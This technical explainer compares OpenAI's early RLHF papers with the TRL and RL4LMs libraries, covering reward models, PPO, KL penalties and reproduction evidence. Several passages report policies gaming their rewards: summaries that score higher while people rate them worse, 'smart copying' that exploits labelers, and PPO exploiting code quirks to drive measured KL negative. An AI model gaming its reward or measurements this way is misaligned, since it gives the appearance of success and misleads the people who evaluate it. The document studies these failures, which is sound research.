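# Early open RLHF libraries and OpenAI's preference-learning results: TRL, trlX and RL4LMs

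## What OpenAI published, and what counts as matching it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would choose, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model until the second model scores its text highly. Earlier work had mostly applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. Two OpenAI papers then applied it to large pretrained language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts.

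OpenAI released some code with each paper, but outsiders could not easily apply it to a new model and task. Three open libraries filled that gap. Leandro von Werra started TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) in 2020 and later developed it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. CarperAI, a research group with roots in the volunteer collective EleutherAI, released trlX in October 2022 as an expanded fork of TRL for larger models. The Allen Institute for AI released RL4LMs the same month, with several reinforcement-learning algorithms and a set of text-generation tasks for testing them. All three teams published example runs, mostly on film-review sentiment and summarization, to show that their code worked. Judging those runs requires some knowledge of what OpenAI trained, what it measured, and how much of its work others could reproduce.

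### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. A pretrained model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in human-written examples of the task, such as Reddit posts followed by the posters' own summaries. One copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, a rule for choosing the next token, which reinforcement learning will change. Another copy is frozen and becomes the reference model, used during training to measure how far the policy has drifted.

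The reward model gives a text one number. As Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe it, training starts from the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. For a prompt x, a text y⁺ that a person chose and a text y⁻ that the person rejected, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

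The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two texts score the same, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen text scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding 10 to every score would change neither number because the formula uses only the difference, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary until somebody sets it.

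Reinforcement learning then maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the policy, π₀ the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the expected reward is r − β · KL. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few phrasings, and to keep its texts similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful.

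The code applies the penalty to every token but adds the reward model's score only at the last one. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and von Werra give an example in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). A response has three tokens whose log probabilities have moved by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 relative to the reference model, and the whole response scores 0.4. With β at 0.15, the tokens receive rewards of about 0.05, 0.006 and 0.305. (The post prints the penalty with a plus sign, but the formula needs a minus.) The third token receives less than the full 0.4 because the policy favors it more than the reference model does, so the penalty reduces its reward.

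Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that uses these rewards to update the policy. It samples a batch of responses and reuses it for several rounds of updates. In each round, it divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability when the response was sampled. It multiplies this ratio by the token's advantage, a measure of how much better the response turned out than expected at that point. The updates make tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely. PPO clips the ratio to limit how much the policy can gain from one batch before it has to sample new responses. With the usual clip setting of 0.2, making a token with positive advantage more likely stops improving the objective once its ratio passes 1.2, and making a token with negative advantage less likely stops improving it once its ratio drops below 0.8.

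PPO gets its expected reward from the value function, which estimates at each token the reward still to come. If the estimate jumps when a word appears, that word gets the credit. Without the value function, every token in a good summary would get the same credit, including bad tokens. Huang and colleagues observe that a trained value function in effect acts as a reward model for each token.

### Story continuations, not film reviews

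Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for their main experiments. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. The model then received a passage of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more.

Their first experiment used no human labelers. The team trained a small classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its log odds that a text is positive as the true reward. They then simulated a labeler who always picks the continuation with the highest reward, which let them measure how many choices the method needs. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, a 124-million-parameter policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. They also compared PPO with the best possible policy for a given β, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), where r is the reward. They estimated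 that policy's reward by drawing many samples. After 2 million training episodes, each a single prompt and response, PPO still fell clearly short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

This is the OpenAI experiment closest to the libraries' film-review examples, but it used different data. Its prompts came from books, and its classifier was trained on Amazon reviews. The paper does not include the IMDB sentiment task, in which a model continues the opening of a film review so that a classifier rates it positive, and OpenAI published no IMDB figure to match.

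With real labelers, OpenAI got strong style results from few labels. Hired workers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. For a choice among four, the reward-model loss is the negative log of a fraction: e^r for the chosen text over the sum of e^r for all four. With only two texts, this reduces to the pairwise formula. After 5,000 such choices, labelers preferred the trained model to the untuned one in 88% of contexts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. (The paper's introduction gives 86% where its results table gives 88%.) They also preferred the sentiment model to the one trained on the Amazon classifier in 77% of contexts. This matters for any library example that relies on a classifier, because OpenAI's labelers found a policy optimized for an off-the-shelf sentiment score a poor substitute for one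 trained on human choices. Quadrupling the labels to 20,000 made almost no difference, with labelers splitting 48 to 52 between the two models.

### The smart copiers

For summarization, the same team collected 60,000 four-way choices on each of two datasets, Reddit's TL;DR posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They gathered labels throughout training so people always judged recent output. In the main runs, the policy started from plain GPT-2, without SFT.

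On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the trained model to the SFT baseline 97% of the time and to the human-written summaries 96% of the time. But a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the post beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons. These results arose because the trained models were what the paper calls "smart copiers". The Reddit model copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and the news model did so 98% of the time.

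The model copied selectively. On Reddit, its summary began with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or another empty greeting. The untuned model also skipped greetings, so this selectivity may not come from the reward model. Copying also made summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from the SFT model, which paraphrased freely and often confused one person with another.

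*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the copying partly to how the summaries were labeled. OpenAI had told workers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, so a worker in a hurry could simply choose whichever summary copied. The researchers themselves thought the human summaries were better. According to the paper's appendix, two authors picked the same summary in 61% of Reddit comparisons, while an author and a hired worker agreed in 38%, with chance at 25%. The 96% win rate over human summaries is therefore a real result but not one OpenAI wanted, and a library that reproduced it would have reproduced a labeling failure.

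### Summaries that people preferred, 2020

For the second project, Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169 that their posters had summarized in 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts concern relationships. The team switched from continuous labeling to batches. They hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On a test subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The released dataset contains 64,832 pairwise comparisons.

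The policies were GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and this time SFT on the filtered posts always came before PPO. The value function, which had shared a network with the policy in 2019, was now a separate network initialized from the reward model. In a direct test, the separate network led to higher reward but used more memory.

| | 2019, style tasks | 2019, TL;DR | 2020, TL;DR |
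|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774M | 774M | 1.3B and 6.7B |
| Starting point | GPT-2 tuned on novels | GPT-2 | SFT on TL;DR |
| Response length | 24 tokens | up to 75 tokens | up to 48 tokens |
| PPO episodes | 2 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 | 512 (1.3B), 256 (6.7B) |
| Rounds per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Initial learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) |
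| β | adjusted to hold KL near a target | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The main result is a win rate, the share of posts on which labelers preferred the model's summary to the one the post's author wrote. The 1.3B model reached 61% after PPO, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. OpenAI reported 70% for the 6.7B model in its announcement. Labelers preferred longer summaries, and the models' summaries had grown toward the length limit, so the team fitted a regression to estimate the preference at equal length. This lowered the 6.7B model's win rate to about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of the gap between the supervised and PPO-trained models at that size.

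Reward-model accuracy is harder to reduce to one number because it depends heavily on which summaries the model has to tell apart. On pairs from the 6.7B supervised model, OpenAI's 1.3B and 6.7B reward models agreed with labelers 67.5% and 69.7% of the time, respectively. On pairs from the 6.7B model after PPO, agreement fell to 57.4% and 62.3%. People also found those pairs hard, and two labelers agreed about 60% of the time. Accuracy also rose with scale. Across seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, OpenAI found that doubling the model size added about 1.8 percentage points and doubling the data added about 1.1. OpenAI trained each reward model from between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the best, so an outsider with one run may get lower accuracy.

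ROUGE, which scores word overlap between a generated summary and a human-written one, gives different results from the win rates. Stiennon and colleagues found that their PPO-trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models on TL;DR, though they show the values only in a chart. In the 2019 work, PPO raised the SFT model's TL;DR score from 11.9 to 12.5, averaged over three variants of ROUGE. Sampling temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, may account for much of the conflict. The 2019 team sampled TL;DR summaries at 0.7. The 2020 team reported results at zero and remarked that at higher temperatures their PPO-trained models beat the supervised ones on ROUGE too. Whether to expect ROUGE to rise after PPO therefore depends on the temperature, which example runs do not always state. ROUGE is also a weak guide to quality, since its agreement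 with labelers fell from about 57% on pairs from supervised models to about 50%, the level of chance, on pairs from the PPO-trained model.

A rising reward curve also doesn't show by itself that summaries are improving. OpenAI trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked labelers to judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell. With the most optimization, summaries that scored higher were worse.

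At the end of reward-model training, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and the libraries had to decide whether to copy this step. (In 2019 the team had scaled scores to mean zero and variance one on the untuned model's samples.) A constant shift doesn't change which summary ranks higher, but it matters when the code assigns a fixed score. In 2019 a summary without a line break in the right place received −1 regardless of content, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 code did the same to summaries that lacked an end-of-text (EOS) token. A score of −1 is a penalty if human-written summaries average 0, but if the raw scores center on −3, it rewards the model for never stopping.

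### What outsiders could actually run

For the 2019 project, OpenAI released training code for both the reward model and the policy, some trained models and part of the human labels. The code covers only the simpler setting in which all labels exist before training starts, so it leaves out the continuous labeling used for the main summarization results. It works only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, although the labels came from runs with the larger model. In the README of *lm-human-preferences*, OpenAI lists TensorFlow 1.13.1 and machines with eight V100 graphics processors, says it has moved the files to a different cloud provider, and warns that the code "may no longer work".

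Hugging Face reported that part of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or lost, and substituted similar public datasets. shuyuthriving asked for the missing book passages and the TL;DR training subset in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*. OpenAI's program ran only on eight V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each, because smaller cards ran out of memory and the newer A100 did not work with the old TensorFlow. Only Amazon's cloud rented out such a machine, at $31.21 an hour. One summarization run took almost four days, so a single random seed cost nearly $3,000.

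The 2020 release, by contrast, provided plenty of data but little training code. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) links the full set of comparisons, the human evaluation scores and the filtered posts. It has commands for generating summaries with the released 1.3B models and scoring them with the reward model, but none for training. OpenAI did not release the 6.7B models, which produced the best results. Rebuilding one would have taken a lot of compute, since PPO alone took about 320 GPU-days.

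Readers who wanted to retrain the models had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper and fragments of code, and could get it wrong. The paper gives 1 million PPO episodes. Huang and colleagues had the 116,722 posts in the released training split and made an "educated guess" that OpenAI had cycled through them, which would take about eight and a half passes. But according to the appendix to OpenAI's paper, OpenAI used a larger pool of 287,790 posts for PPO, because that stage needs no human-written summaries. With about 5% held out, 1 million episodes is fewer than four passes. Nobody has shown that the difference matters much, but it means that even a careful reproduction trained on different prompts from the original.

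### Three strengths of match

"It reproduces OpenAI's result" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest kind of match is a change in the same direction. Reward goes up during training, or people prefer the text after PPO to the text before it, as they did at OpenAI. This shows that the code optimizes something, which is useful to know about a new library but is weak evidence of a match. In Huang and colleagues' work, two runs with 1-billion-parameter models drifted far from their starting point and reached a higher penalized reward than the other runs. When GPT-3.5 compared their summaries with human-written ones, it chose the model's less than 20% of the time. Hugging Face had a similar problem with OpenAI's 2019 summarization task. Reward rose, but the sample outputs looked overfitted and did not clearly show the smart copying.

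A stricter standard is to reproduce the same measured number. A win rate of 61% depends on the judge, the baseline text, the test posts and the sampling temperature, so all of these must match too. The best 6.9B model from Huang and colleagues beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, compared with 70% for OpenAI's, but GPT-3.5 judged the former and hired people judged the latter, so the gap is little evidence of which model is better. Reward-model accuracy also depends on the test data. On OpenAI's released validation comparisons, Huang and colleagues measured 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% for their 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B models. Within that validation set, the 1B model's accuracy ranges from 50.8% on one batch of labels to 77.1% on another, so a library that tested on an easy batch could report a figure well above OpenAI's with a worse model.

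The strictest standard is to match OpenAI's learning curves, so that reward, KL and other quantities follow OpenAI's step by step through training, with the same settings and several random seeds. Comparing the curves tends to reveal errors that cancel out in a final score. This requires running OpenAI's program alongside the new one, which Hugging Face did in 2023 for the two style tasks, with nearly identical curves. However, the team had to replace the lost book data, and it did not attempt to reproduce summarization, which it had found slow and brittle to train.

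What OpenAI published also limits how closely each example could match its results. OpenAI published no number or curve for IMDB, so a sentiment run can match only the direction of the style results. Matching a number on TL;DR is feasible because OpenAI released the comparisons, the posts and a 1.3B model that anyone can evaluate with the same judge. A TL;DR learning curve is much harder to check because OpenAI left no instructions for rerunning the training that would produce one.

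## TRL's first example: GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews

Leandro von Werra built TRL and its film-review example together in the spring of 2020. The example starts from Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb*, a model whose commit history goes back to March 28 of that year. Von Werra describes an early release of TRL in *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The release is an 18-kilobyte download and supports only GPT-2. It uses PyTorch, whereas OpenAI had used TensorFlow, but von Werra writes that its PPO code "largely follows the structure" of Ziegler and colleagues' paper.

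TRL added two pieces to Hugging Face's library of language models. One is a version of GPT-2 with a value head, an extra output that produces one number per token and acts as the value function. The value head shares a network with the policy, as in OpenAI's 2019 work. The other piece is a trainer that takes a prompt, a response and a reward, then runs the PPO update. The reward can come from a person, a classifier or any other function that returns a number.

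Von Werra first kept the code in his personal GitHub account. He then joined Hugging Face's open-source team, and by version 0.1.1 the company hosted the documentation. Hugging Face's *TRL*, as the documentation is titled, lists BLOOM and GPT-Neo as further supported models and uses the film-review run as its in-depth example. The repository later moved to the company's account. TRL has since expanded beyond PPO, and Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month.

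The main example has two published versions. The 2020 original ran for 100 steps. A later rerun, in the notebook that Hugging Face put in the documentation, used a different classifier and ran for 79 steps. The procedure is otherwise much the same, but the rewards are on different scales.

### One training step

Von Werra began with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on the IMDB dataset of 50,000 film reviews. The recipe in Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB* joins all the reviews into one file, separated by the EOS token, and trains for a single pass with standard settings. The dataset contains both positive and negative reviews, so the fine-tuned model writes both. Fine-tuning provided a starting model that already wrote the right kind of text, which is also why OpenAI had fine-tuned on novels.

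Von Werra later told a user that this stage is not strictly necessary but makes training more stable. It also makes the KL penalty more meaningful, because the reference model then writes reviews too. The user had skipped the stage and got repetitive snippets, though a reward that was never negative may also have contributed.

Each reinforcement-learning step starts with 256 reviews. Hugging Face's notebook *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* uses the first few tokens of each review as a prompt. The settings give a range of 2 to 8 tokens, but the code excludes the top value, so prompts have 2 to 7. Continuations have 4 to 15 tokens for the same reason. The policy samples them without cutting off unlikely tokens or lowering the temperature.

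A classifier reads the prompt and continuation together and returns two raw scores, or logits, one for negative and one for positive sentiment. The positive logit is the reward. For the 2020 run, von Werra trained a large BERT model, a network suited to classifying text, on 80% of the IMDB reviews. According to Hugging Face's *BERT-IMDB*, it classified 90% of the reviews in its validation set correctly. The rerun used a smaller model, and Hugging Face's *distilbert-imdb* gives its accuracy as 92.8%. Both figures were measured on the dataset's own reviews, so they don't show how reliable the classifiers are on the fragments of 6 to 22 tokens they judge in this example.

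The strength of the KL penalty, β, starts at 0.2. PPO makes four passes over the 256 reviews before the policy samples new ones. The number of passes and the learning rate match the settings OpenAI used for its style tasks, and von Werra said he had run few experiments with other settings.

Von Werra's GPU had only enough memory to train on one review at a time, so TRL updated the model after every review. OpenAI made one update per pass, using the whole batch. As a result, TRL made 1,024 updates per step, compared with OpenAI's 4.

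### One review in numbers

Suppose the prompt is "this movie" and the policy continues it with "was really good!!". In the notebook, the classifier scores this sentence 2.557 for positive and −2.295 for negative, so the reward is 2.557. The token probabilities below are invented for illustration, and β is 0.2.

| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log ratio | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
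| was | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.105 | 0.021 |
| really | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.405 | −0.081 |
| good | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.099 | −0.220 |
| !! | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 2.557 − 0.139 = 2.418 |

The token rewards add up to 2.14, which is the classifier's score minus a total penalty of 0.42. "Good" made the review positive, but it has the lowest reward in the table because the policy has tripled its probability and the classifier's score is added only at the end. The value function has to give "good" credit for that later score.

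The penalty is weak compared with the possible reward for positive sentiment. If the sentence ends in "bad!!" instead, the notebook's classifier gives a logit of −2.727 for the positive class, which is 5.28 points lower. By OpenAI's formula, the best possible policy would multiply the odds of the good sentence over the bad one by e^(5.28/0.2), or about 300 billion. With β at 0.2, the policy can therefore stop writing negative reviews almost entirely, but how far it moves depends on how long it trains and how β changes during training.

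The choice of logit also affects the penalty's weight relative to the reward. OpenAI used the log odds, which for a two-way classifier are the positive logit minus the negative one. For the good sentence that is 4.85, nearly twice TRL's reward, so the same β would weigh about twice as heavily in TRL as it would with log odds. Changing the classifier has a similar effect. The 2020 BERT model gave about 4.2 to the continuations it scored highest, while the rerun's classifier gives 2.56 to an extremely positive sentence.

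### What the logs and samples show

Von Werra published the logs of a run through Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training. His report there, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, gives a running time of about two hours on one P6000 graphics processor, and the rerun took about as long on a V100. In the first 10 steps the rewards vary widely and the reviews are mediocre. After that the average rises and a solid band of high rewards appears. The revised report, *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, adds that PPO's updates took more time than generating the reviews, which is unsurprising with 1,024 updates per step.

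The rerun notebook also compares the model's continuations of 16 prompts before and after training. The mean reward rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. If the classifier's positive and negative logits are roughly equal in size and opposite in sign, as they are in the notebook's examples, its estimate of the chance that the median continuation is positive rose from about 25% to about 99%. The mean after training is well below the median because some continuations still scored badly.

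Sixteen continuations are too few for a precise average. The notebook also draws their prompts from the same 24,895 reviews as the training prompts, and the run had already used about four fifths of those reviews. The continuations are new samples, so the model cannot simply have memorized good answers, but the notebook includes no test on unseen reviews.

The notebook sets a target KL of 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), summed over the continuation, and raises or lowers β to reach it. Hugging Face notes that the run had not reached this target and would need longer training or a higher starting β. A higher β pulls the policy back toward the reference model, which implies that KL was above 6. With the notebook's settings, β can change by at most about half a percent per step, so 79 steps could raise it only from 0.2 to about 0.3.

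Six nats is already more KL than this task needs. If half of the reference model's continuations are positive, a policy that wrote only those, with their relative probabilities unchanged, would have a KL of log 2, or 0.7 nats. A KL of 6 corresponds to keeping only the top 1 in 400. The run therefore seems to have moved much further from the reference model than it needed to, and it still produced some negative reviews. Ziegler and colleagues had also found that PPO fell well short of the best reward available for a given KL, so this result doesn't indicate a fault specific to TRL.

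Von Werra judged from the logged run that the model stayed "reasonably close" to where it started. The same plots had helped him find a more basic problem, in which PPO exploited quirks of the text-generation code to push the measured KL below zero, which added a bonus to the reward.

The model card for the 2020 run, Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-pos*, prints three continuations from before and after training, all cut short:

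| Prompt | Before | Reward | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'd never seen a | heavier, woodier example of Victorian archite... | 3.30 | film of this caliber, and I think it's wonder... | 4.16 |
| I love John's work | but I actually have to write language as in w... | −1.90 | and I hereby recommend this film. I am really... | 4.16 |
| I's a big struggle | to see anyone who acts in that way. by Jim Th... | −1.60 | , but overall I'm happy with the changes even ... | 2.65 |

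The trained model's continuations are positive, readable and about films, as the task required. The first row shows a weakness in the reward, since the classifier gave 3.30 to what looks like a remark about heavy Victorian architecture. The two best continuations have almost identical scores, 4.1587 and 4.1592, which suggests that the classifier was near its ceiling. At that point a better review scores barely higher than a good one, so the policy gets little extra reward for improving.

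### Choosing the sentiment with a label

Von Werra's second notebook trains one model to write negative, neutral or positive reviews on request. It puts "[negative]", "[neutral]" or "[positive]" in front of the prompt and rewards the model when the review's sentiment matches the label. The run took 200 steps of 256 reviews each, or 51,200 reviews in total, twice as many as in the first notebook.

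This is a harder test of the code, because a policy that had learned to add the same praise to every prompt would do well in the first notebook and fail here. Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-ctrl* shows the opening "I watched this movie when" with each label. The continuation is "it was released and was awful" with "[negative]", which received a reward of 3.13, and "I was younger it was wonderful" with "[positive]", which received 4.23.

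The neutral label worked less well. Its three examples earned −1.35, 0.21 and 0.85, while all six examples for the other two labels earned more than 3. One neutral continuation reads "a bit of Rocket power.783287". The card shows that the labels can work, but it gives only these nine continuations and no success rate.

### How far it matches OpenAI's experiment

The closest OpenAI experiment is the one with simulated labelers. The model size matches, but most of the rest differs.

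| | OpenAI, simulated labelers | TRL, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Novels | IMDB reviews |
| Policy size | 124M | 124M |
| Prompt | 32–64 tokens | 2–7 tokens |
| Continuation | 24 tokens | 4–15 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1 |
| Classifier's training text | Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews |
| Reward | Log odds, or a reward model trained on simulated choices | Positive logit |
| KL target | 8 nats | 6 nats |
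| Samples | 2 million | 25,600 in 2020; about 20,200 in the rerun |
| Random seeds | 5 | 1 per published run |

TRL's KL target is lower than OpenAI's but looser per token, because its texts are shorter. OpenAI's target of 8 nats over 24 tokens allows 0.33 nats per token, while TRL's target of about 6 nats over an average of 9.5 tokens allows 0.63.

TRL used about 1% as many samples as OpenAI, but it updated the model after every review. Its 2020 run made about 102,000 updates over 100 steps, while OpenAI's, with batches of 1,024, made fewer than 8,000. TRL therefore got more training out of each sample, which suited von Werra, who had one graphics processor.

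In both TRL's run and OpenAI's experiment, PPO raised a classifier's sentiment score while a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from the original model. The results agree only in the direction of this change. The reward values and learning curves cannot be compared, because the two projects used different classifiers on different texts.

### The case for a known reward, and against reading too much into it

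A task that needs little compute and has a fixed reward is a sensible first example for a new library. In late 2020, a user who wanted to adapt TRL to a newer version of its main dependency asked for a quantitative way to check that the code still worked. Von Werra suggested watching the IMDB rewards, since GPT-2 needed only an hour or two to train. A few weeks later, another user ran both notebooks to test a proposed change. A test as long as OpenAI's summarization run, which took several days on eight processors, would have been far less useful.

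A fixed reward also makes failures easier to diagnose. When training with a learned reward model goes wrong, the fault may lie in the human comparisons, the reward model or PPO. Here the classifier's score is the goal by definition, so if it doesn't rise, the fault is in the reinforcement learning or its settings. OpenAI used its simulated labelers partly for this reason. A film review of a dozen words is also easy to check by eye, so someone can notice if the policy is getting high scores with nonsense.

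Using a classifier's score as the reward removes most of what makes RLHF difficult. Nobody compared two of the model's reviews, and there was no reward model to train on such comparisons. The run therefore cannot show whether TRL works when labelers disagree, or when a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. The IMDB labels come from people, but they record whether a reviewer liked a film, not which of two continuations a reader would prefer. OpenAI's labelers had also liked training on a classifier's score less than training on human choices.

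Later users have sometimes described this task as RLHF, although the training loop contains no human feedback on the model's text. The card for *PPO-GPT2-IMDB*, a user's rerun on Hugging Face, presents the same GPT-2 model and classifier as the "classic RLHF workflow". The small models also limit what the task can show about the quality of writing. *Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2023 paper on a method that trains on preferences without PPO, used the IMDB task but replaced both the policy and the classifier with larger models. The appendix, reprinted on HackerNoon as *fine tuning gpt 2 for imdb sentiment analysis*, gives the reason: the default models wrote low-quality text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

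## RL4LMs: film reviews and news summaries with automatic rewards

The film-review task reappeared in October 2022 in RL4LMs, as part of a much larger comparison. The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) built the library with the University of Washington, Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS and other partners. Critics had called reinforcement learning too unstable for language models, and researchers disagreed about whether it was more worthwhile than collecting more human-written examples. To test this, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) released the library with a benchmark, GRUE, and a variant of PPO called NLPO, in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*

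Von Werra had modeled TRL's PPO on OpenAI's, but the RL4LMs team adapted stable-baselines3, a general collection of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and connected it to Hugging Face's language models. Users write a configuration file that names a dataset, a model, a reward and an algorithm. The repository page, AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, lists four algorithms (PPO, NLPO and the older A2C and TRPO) and more than 20 text metrics that can serve as rewards. The library also includes two toy rewards, for writing numbers in increasing order and for writing dates, as quick checks that an algorithm works. The team took the KL penalty from Ziegler and colleagues, along with the rule that adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target.

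### One token per move

The algorithms in stable-baselines3 work on any task that has states, actions and rewards. Ramamurthy and colleagues fit text generation into that form as follows:

- The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far.
- An action is the choice of the next token, from about 50,000 for GPT-2 or 32,000 for T5, a Google model that reads one text and writes another.
- Each action adds its token to the state. The episode ends at an EOS token or at a length limit.
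- The task reward arrives at the end and may depend on a human-written reference text. The KL penalty applies at every token. (The paper's formula has the two log probabilities the wrong way round, which would reward drift instead of penalizing it.)

The policy then learns to maximize the discounted sum of rewards. For the token at position t, that sum is

G(t) = R(t) + γ · R(t+1) + γ² · R(t+2) + …

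where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, every token gets full credit for the final score. Ramamurthy and colleagues call this a bandit setting, because it amounts to treating the whole text as a single action, and they attribute it to most earlier work, including OpenAI's. With γ at 0.95, the first of 48 tokens gets 9% of the final score. With γ at 0.99, it gets 62%. The team gives both values for its film-review runs, 0.95 in the main text and 0.99 in the appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess.

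### Seven tasks, none of them TL;DR

GRUE covers these tasks:

| Dataset | Input | Text to write |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Start of a film review | A positive continuation |
| CommonGen | A few words | A sensible sentence that uses them all |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News article | Summary |
| ToTTo | Highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table | A description of them |
| IWSLT-17 | English text | German translation |
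| NarrativeQA | A story and a question about it | Answer |
| DailyDialog | A conversation | The next reply |

The team added DailyDialog in November 2022, which probably explains why the paper counts six tasks in some places and seven in others.

The summarization task in GRUE is CNN/Daily Mail, not OpenAI's Reddit task. Readers of the code might think otherwise, because RL4LMs puts "TL;DR:" after each article from XSum, another news dataset, as a cue to summarize. Ziegler and colleagues had also trained on CNN/Daily Mail in 2019, but their reward came from human choices, while RL4LMs computes its rewards from word overlap with a reference summary.

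RL4LMs applies PPO and the KL penalty to different rewards from OpenAI's, so its GRUE results cannot be compared with OpenAI's figures. It is therefore not a reproduction of either OpenAI paper, and Ramamurthy and colleagues did not present it as one. They said they could not compare their results with OpenAI's later work on a 175-billion-parameter model because the data was private. GRUE is still useful for judging OpenAI's recipe, because the team ran each setting several times and removed parts of the recipe one by one.

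### The film-review experiment

The runs use the smallest GPT-2, as TRL's did, but PPO can start from the model without first fine-tuning it on reviews. The prompts are far longer than TRL's, at up to 64 tokens of a review. The model then writes 48 more tokens, choosing each from the 50 most likely. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the text is, given by a DistilBERT classifier trained on the dataset's labels. For comparison, the team trained an SFT model on positive reviews only.

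Training was very short. Each step in this setup is one token, so a run of 64,000 steps covers only about 1,300 continuations. TRL's original run used 25,600, and OpenAI's experiment with simulated labelers used 2 million.

The scores below are means and standard deviations over five random seeds, measured on validation reviews. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to an untuned GPT-2, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The runs with a KL penalty use a KL target of 0.1.

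| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 ± 0.006 | 32.2 ± 0.1 |
| SFT | 0.539 ± 0.004 | 35.5 ± 0.1 |
| PPO | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 33.8 ± 0.2 |
| NLPO | 0.611 ± 0.023 | 33.8 ± 0.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.626 ± 0.014 | 35.0 ± 0.3 |
| SFT, then NLPO | 0.620 ± 0.014 | 34.8 ± 0.3 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 41.9 ± 1.8 |
| NLPO, no KL penalty | 0.858 ± 0.029 | 41.4 ± 1.8 |

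PPO raised sentiment more than SFT did and reduced fluency less. This result points in the same direction as OpenAI's style results and TRL's run, and it is better evidence than TRL's single runs because it used five seeds. But the gain was modest. In TRL's rerun, by comparison, the classifier's estimated probability that the median continuation was positive rose from about 25% to about 99%.

The KL target accounts for much of that difference. Ramamurthy and colleagues measure KL per token, so their target allows 0.1 nats per token, compared with about 0.33 at OpenAI and 0.63 in TRL. The small number of samples matters less, since the runs without a penalty reached 0.84 with just as few. Long prompts probably also lower the score, because a review that has been negative for 64 tokens is hard to make positive.

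Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 continuations from each model for sentiment and coherence, with three workers per text. PPO averaged 3.58 for sentiment, compared with 3.10 for the untrained model and 3.43 for SFT. Only its lead over the untrained model was statistically significant (p = 0.59 against SFT). Coherence ratings hardly differed among the three. The workers agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, so small differences in these ratings are weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

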